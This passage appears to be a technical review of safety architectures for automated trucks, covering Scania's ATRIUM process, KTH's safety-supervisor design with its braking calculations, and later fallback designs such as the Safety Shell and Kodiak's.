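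Both statements can be true if quality includes documentation, as it should for a safety engineer. But the earlier wording is more precise, and it gives no reason to think that the trucks themselves would be safer. The control group came from a "sister organization", so the two teams differed in more than their choice of process. A comparison of one function also cannot separate the effect of ATRIUM from the skill of the architects who used it.

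Mohan also claims in the thesis that the methods uncovered weaknesses in the architecture that Scania's earlier, less systematic practice had missed. This would be a stronger argument for the methods than better records. But confidentiality prevented Mohan from publishing the details of the case studies, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether another kind of careful review would have found them.

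### Use at Scania and afterwards

Scania had adopted ATRIUM as a standard way of working by the time the paper appeared in 2017. The authors planned to try it next on a level 4 function and to build software support for it. According to Mohan, a prototype tool was part of Scania's tool chain by early 2018 and reduced the manual work of record-keeping. Svahn reported in 2019 that the process had shown which safety mechanisms the existing architecture lacked, and that Scania would use the project's methods in its further work on autonomous vehicles.

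These reports come from people who developed the process, but the adoption is still good evidence that ATRIUM was useful to the company's architects. They are unlikely to keep using a demanding routine that gives them nothing, and the same company had already abandoned ATAM because of the effort. The adoption doesn't show that ATRIUM reduced accidents, and evidence of that could hardly have existed by then, since Svahn still expected autonomy to reach the market only some way in the future.

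Mohan and Törngren's *AD-EYE* is the closest thing to a later technical check. They used simulation to test and refine some of the requirements from the ATRIUM study, and to check assumptions such as the field of view that certain sensors needed. For instance, a manufacturer might want to reuse a camera fitted for emergency braking, and simulated traffic can show that its view to the sides is too narrow. They called the results preliminary because the simulation platform was not yet mature enough to work through all the requirements.

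No one outside the project appears to have published an evaluation of ATRIUM. Scania and KTH continued to collaborate until 2021 in the PRYSTINE project, where they worked on a gap that Mohan had acknowledged, the lack of figures for how often parts of the architecture would fail. They developed a separate Matlab program, SMP-Tool, for quantitative safety analysis. Vinnova's *ECSEL 2017 RIA Prystine Scania* (2021) reports "very promising results" from selected case studies of the program, but describes its use in regular industrial projects as still to be achieved.

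## Designing a safety supervisor that can take over

ATRIUM helps architects plan for the failure of one part at a time. The ADI is the most difficult part to plan for, because it contains complex software, including machine learning whose failures are hard to predict. Törngren and colleagues doubted that a manufacturer could show, with 2018 engineering practices, that such software meets the highest ASIL.

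Aircraft makers often install more than one copy of a critical control system. A second ADI could keep a truck running when the first breaks down, but Törngren and colleagues give three reasons why it would not establish that the truck is safe. Two copies of software that nobody can fully analyse are no easier to assure than one. A single cause, such as a bug present in both, can disable them together. If the maker installs two different systems to avoid shared bugs, the systems will sometimes disagree, and the truck needs a way to choose between them.

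Törngren and colleagues pair the nominal channel with a simpler safety supervisor, which only has to recognise a failure and bring the truck to a minimal risk condition. They favour building the supervisor with predictable algorithms derived from physical models, because engineers can analyse these more easily than machine learning.

The idea extends the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a high-performance controller runs a machine while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. Engineers calculate in advance the range of states from which the simple controller can still recover, and a monitor switches to it before the machine leaves that range. Only the simple controller and the switching then need the strongest proof.

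This calculation assumes a closed world, in which engineers can work out the relevant states at design time. Public roads are too varied for that, so Törngren and colleagues add an estimate of risk that the truck updates as it drives. They also see a possible saving, because the maker may be able to develop the nominal channel to a lower ASIL if the supervisor is responsible for detecting when that channel breaks a safety limit. The supervisor then needs very rigorous development, which is affordable only if the supervisor stays simple.

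### From detection to a safe manoeuvre

The supervisor has its own sensors, which Törngren and colleagues imagine as more reliable versions of those in today's emergency braking systems. It also receives three sets of data from the nominal channel: the condition of that channel's sensors and software, the objects it has detected and their expected movements, and its planned path. The platform reports its own condition to both channels.

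One part of the supervisor uses these data to check the nominal channel. If it finds a critical error, it triggers a switch that cuts off the nominal channel's commands to the platform. A second part then drives, using a simplified model of the surroundings. This part runs throughout the trip and always has a safe manoeuvre ready, so it can take over without a start-up delay. Depending on the situation, it might make an emergency stop or steer to the side of the road.

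The supervisor can also fail, so it can send the nominal channel a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, the nominal channel treats the supervisor as failed and takes the truck to a minimal risk condition while it still can. This costs less than adding a second supervisor, but every supervisor breakdown ends a trip. The signal shows only that the supervisor is running. A supervisor with a bug in its risk calculation could keep sending it, so the supervisor also needs to check itself for errors.

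Törngren and colleagues consider four sources of hazardous events: random hardware faults, systematic faults such as bugs, performance limitations, and situations outside the ADI, such as another motorist driving carelessly. They divide the work of detecting and handling these events as follows.

| Source | Nominal channel | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users and outside events | Detects and responds | No direct responsibility |
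| Faults in the platform | Detects and responds | No direct responsibility |
| Hardware or systematic faults in the nominal channel | Checks itself | Checks the nominal channel and takes over |
| Hardware or systematic faults in the supervisor | Responds when the live signal stops | Checks itself |
| One fault that affects both channels | No protection while driving | No protection while driving |
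| Performance limitations in either channel | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The only protection against a fault that affects both channels is to prevent it during design. The table assigns responsibility for platform faults to the nominal channel alone, but elsewhere Törngren and colleagues include the platform's condition among the reasons for the supervisor to take over.

### When the supervisor should take over

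Two kinds of safety constraint determine when the supervisor takes over. Internal constraints concern the health of the nominal channel. If the nominal channel reports a critical error in itself, the supervisor takes over immediately. The supervisor also checks for errors that the nominal channel has not reported, for example by comparing the truck's intended path with its actual path.

These checks cannot find every error in such complex software, so external constraints concern the traffic situation as a whole. Each channel estimates the risk of harm over the next Δt seconds, taking into account both how likely an accident is and how severe it would be. The situation is acceptable as long as

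R̂(m, Δt) < R_max

where R̂ is the estimated risk, m is the record of what the channel has observed, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and R_max is the highest risk the designers will accept.

Whether the supervisor should take over when the risk exceeds R_max depends on the cause. If another driver swerves in front of the truck, the nominal channel should respond with its own safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over if that manoeuvre doesn't begin or if the nominal channel breaks an internal constraint while carrying it out. In an otherwise normal situation, a high risk estimate from the supervisor means the nominal channel has made an error it has not detected, and the supervisor should take over.

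Both cases start with the same reading, so the supervisor has to work out which one applies, and waiting to see what the nominal channel does takes time. Törngren and colleagues give no rule for how long to wait. They leave the values of Δt and R_max and the formula for the risk to further work.

### A stationary vehicle at 80 km/h

A supervisor may have little time to take over. Suppose a truck travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, takes 1 second to confirm a danger, switch channels and build up brake pressure, then slows at 5 m/s². It covers 22 metres during the delay and 49 metres while braking, so it needs about 72 metres to stop.

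Now suppose a broken-down car is standing in the lane and the nominal channel's perception has missed it, so the channel estimates the risk as low when it should brake or change lanes. It reports no error, and the truck follows the planned path exactly, so none of these internal checks reveals a problem. The supervisor has to detect the car with its own sensors and determine that the risk exceeds R_max and that the nominal channel's plan includes no braking. It should then take over and brake, or steer onto the shoulder if that is clear.

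If the supervisor detects the car at 100 metres, it has about 1.3 seconds before it must begin the takeover. At 60 metres, the truck can no longer stop in time by braking alone and hits the car at about 39 km/h. At a steady 80 km/h the truck covers 72 metres in 3.2 seconds, so a supervisor with a Δt of only 2 seconds would not predict the collision until the truck was 44 metres away.

False alarms are also dangerous. If the supervisor mistakes an overhead sign for a stationary car, the truck brakes to a halt in moving traffic in under 5 seconds. A truck following it with equally good brakes, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, would need to be at least 33 metres behind to avoid hitting it. The false alarm would also end the trip, because the 2018 design cannot return control to the nominal channel. Törngren and colleagues suggest adding this ability as an extension.

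The designers could reduce false alarms by raising R_max or by waiting for a second sensor reading. A higher R_max delays the response to real dangers, and the vehicle travels another 22 metres during every extra second of waiting.

### Perception errors without a fault

In the example, the supervisor protects the truck from a performance limitation, but Törngren and colleagues do not promise that a supervisor can do this. They suggest that simpler, more cautious perception in the supervisor might catch some of what the nominal channel misses, though its false alarms could also create new hazards. They think it reasonable to assume that the supervisor cannot cover every limitation.

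The usual safety analysis makes this harder because ISO 26262 treats a fault and the driving situation as independent. Engineers can therefore rate how often a truck is in a dangerous situation without asking whether that situation causes the fault. But in low sun, the situation causes the camera's error. If the supervisor relies on a similar camera, both channels may miss the same pedestrian, even if they share no hardware or software.

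Functional insufficiencies, which include performance limitations, are probably a larger part of the problem than faults. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements in automated test driving that attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. Test drivers often step in early, so the figures don't measure danger directly, but they suggest that a supervisor that handles only faults would not cover most of the situations in which test drivers took over.

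Törngren and colleagues call their work "both a position paper and problem formulation", and it reports no experiment. Its most useful contribution is the division of responsibilities, which shows what later designers would have to prove.

### The group's follow-up work

A supervisor that takes over needs a safe place to stop the vehicle. *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Svensson, Masson and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Mohan and Törngren, addresses how to plan that stop. A safe stop can end in many places, preferably outside the traffic lanes, whereas ordinary route planning has a set destination. The paper treats the choice as an optimal control problem, in which a computer searches for the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty. Dynamic programming, which builds the best manoeuvre from the best solutions to its smaller steps, can solve this problem but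 is too slow to use on the road.

For real-time use, Svensson and colleagues calculated a set of trajectories in advance, and the vehicle selects one when it has to stop. They used the special features of safe stopping to keep the set small. This suits a supervisor because choosing from a fixed set is easier to check than planning a new path in an emergency. Their proof of concept was a simulation.

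Mohan and Törngren then built both channels into *AD-EYE*. Autoware, an open-source driving system, served as the nominal channel. The safety channel divided the area around the vehicle into cells, rated the safety of each, and used the safe-stop planner to find a path to a stop. It could always override Autoware, and could trigger a safe stop when it detected an error or unsafe behaviour. The simulated vehicle drove with both channels in place.

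Autoware perceived the simulated world through simulated sensors, with blocked views, bad weather and awkward light, while the safety channel received the true positions of everything in it. Mohan and Törngren chose this setup on the assumption that a real supervisor would have robust sensors, and it let them use the safety channel as a reference for judging Autoware. But a supervisor with perfect information never misses a car or mistakes a sign for one, so the simulation could test the switching and the stop but not the supervisor's perception, which is the main difficulty. The software framework also could not reproduce the strict timing of a vehicle's embedded computers, which matters because in the stopping example, a delay of half a second adds 11 metres to the distance.

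In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) designed the logic for switching between normal planners and a safe-stop planner. They verified an abstract version of it with model checking, in which a computer explores every state a model can reach and looks for violations of the requirements. They then installed the supervisor in KTH's Research Concept Vehicle, which drove itself between two parking lots and came to a safe stop when its GPS sensor failed. This is the best evidence from KTH that detection, switching and stopping can work together outside a simulator, but a lost GPS signal is easy for a computer to detect.

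Törngren, Mohan and others also examined how engineers find the dangerous situations that a supervisor's external constraints have to cover. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers published between 2017 and 2020. It distinguishes the condition that triggers an error, such as glare, from the traffic situation that turns the error into harm, such as a short distance to the vehicle ahead. If glare hides that vehicle in a single camera image, software that tracks objects from one image to the next will probably fill in the missing detection. If the glare lasts several seconds and the vehicle is close, it could cause a crash.

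Most of the papers tested their methods in simulation. Zhang and colleagues found no validation that scenarios that were critical in simulation were also critical on real roads, or that the claimed coverage of possible scenarios held there. Research on camera software rarely discussed coverage. A designer could therefore list many dangerous scenarios without knowing how many were missing, so Törngren and colleagues wanted a general risk estimate as well as predefined constraints.

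### Later supervisor designs

Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson (2020), two of whom worked at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, applied a similar idea to a truck in *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving*. Their "safety supervisor" replaces the general risk estimate with a calculation much closer to Simplex. Before the trip, engineers work backwards from the states they consider safe to find the set of all states from which the truck can stay safe despite limited disturbances. At each step, the supervisor predicts which states the next command could lead to, and it brakes if any of them lies outside that set.

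Kojchev and colleagues simulated a 13.6-metre truck travelling at 70 km/h on an empty road, with an error in the steering commands for a bend. The supervisor detected that the truck was about to leave the permitted set and braked in a straight line at 3.3 m/s² until it stopped, which takes about 57 metres. On the simulated bend, with a radius of 400 metres, this would leave the truck about 4 metres off its path, more than the width of the lane. The detection method is promising, but a supervisor may need to steer as well as brake. They left the choice of a suitable manoeuvre, and other traffic, to future work.

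In their survey, Hanselaar and colleagues list the KTH design as able to detect perception errors if they do not occur in both channels at once, which is more than Törngren and colleagues claimed. They also expect the design to be "highly sensitive to channel differences". Two perception systems will often disagree about harmless details, and a supervisor that treats each disagreement as an error will keep stopping the vehicle.

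Their alternative, the Safety Shell, uses two or more channels that can each continue the journey. It checks every channel's planned path against every channel's model of the surroundings. If the active channel's path looks dangerous, the shell calculates how long it can wait before only an emergency manoeuvre will help. It gives the channel that long to correct itself, then switches to another channel with a safe path. Emergency braking is the last resort. In one simulation, the first channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road. The shell kept that channel active with 1.6 seconds left and switched at 1.5 seconds, and the vehicle drove on safely.

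Hanselaar and colleagues compared the shell with several other designs at speeds of 29 to 90 km/h. The design most similar to KTH's was a monitor with a simple fallback by Ayhan Mehmed and colleagues. It does not directly compare the two channels' perception, as KTH's does.

| Simulated error | Monitor with simple fallback | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
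| First channel misses an object | No collisions; no trips completed | No collisions; all trips completed | No collisions; all trips completed |
| First and second channels miss the same object | Collision every time | Collision every time | No collisions; all trips completed |
| Second channel detects a pedestrian who isn't there | No trips completed | All trips completed | All trips completed |

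The first and last rows support the main argument for the shell, that a second capable channel avoids many unnecessary stops. When the false pedestrian appeared in the vehicle's lane, the simple monitor braked at 8 m/s², while the shell's peak braking averaged 0.2 m/s².

The middle row is less informative than it looks, because the third channel prevented the collisions using correct information that the researchers gave it. Real channels might all miss the same object, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap. They also set the shell's risk threshold by the experimenter's own sense of unreasonable risk, so choosing R_max was still a matter of judgement five years after the KTH proposal.

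The shell also requires a maker to buy or develop several full driving systems, which brings back much of the cost and complexity that Törngren and colleagues wanted to avoid. A cheaper remedy, also from Mehmed and colleagues, makes the nominal channel plan only through space that both channels consider free. In the simulations, this prevented the unnecessary stops for falsely detected pedestrians, because the nominal channel had already planned around them. But it couples the two perception systems, which makes it harder to argue that they are independent.

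Developers of driverless trucks now describe their own fallbacks. Torc says its truck can pull off the road at a safe location if a sensor fails. Kodiak AI, another American developer, uses one planner to prepare both the normal path and the fallback path. A separate safety computer carries out the chosen path, and each truck is to have two of these computers. In a demonstration reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, someone cut a cable to the driving system and the truck carried out its fallback. Kodiak had demonstrated this on public roads, and its founder, Don Burnette, said the capability would be "incredibly hard" to add as an afterthought.

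The truck can detect a cut cable immediately. Kodiak's arrangement also differs from the KTH proposal in using the same planner for both paths. If that planner has no information about a stationary car, the fallback path may also lead into the car, unless separate sensors can detect it and stop the truck.
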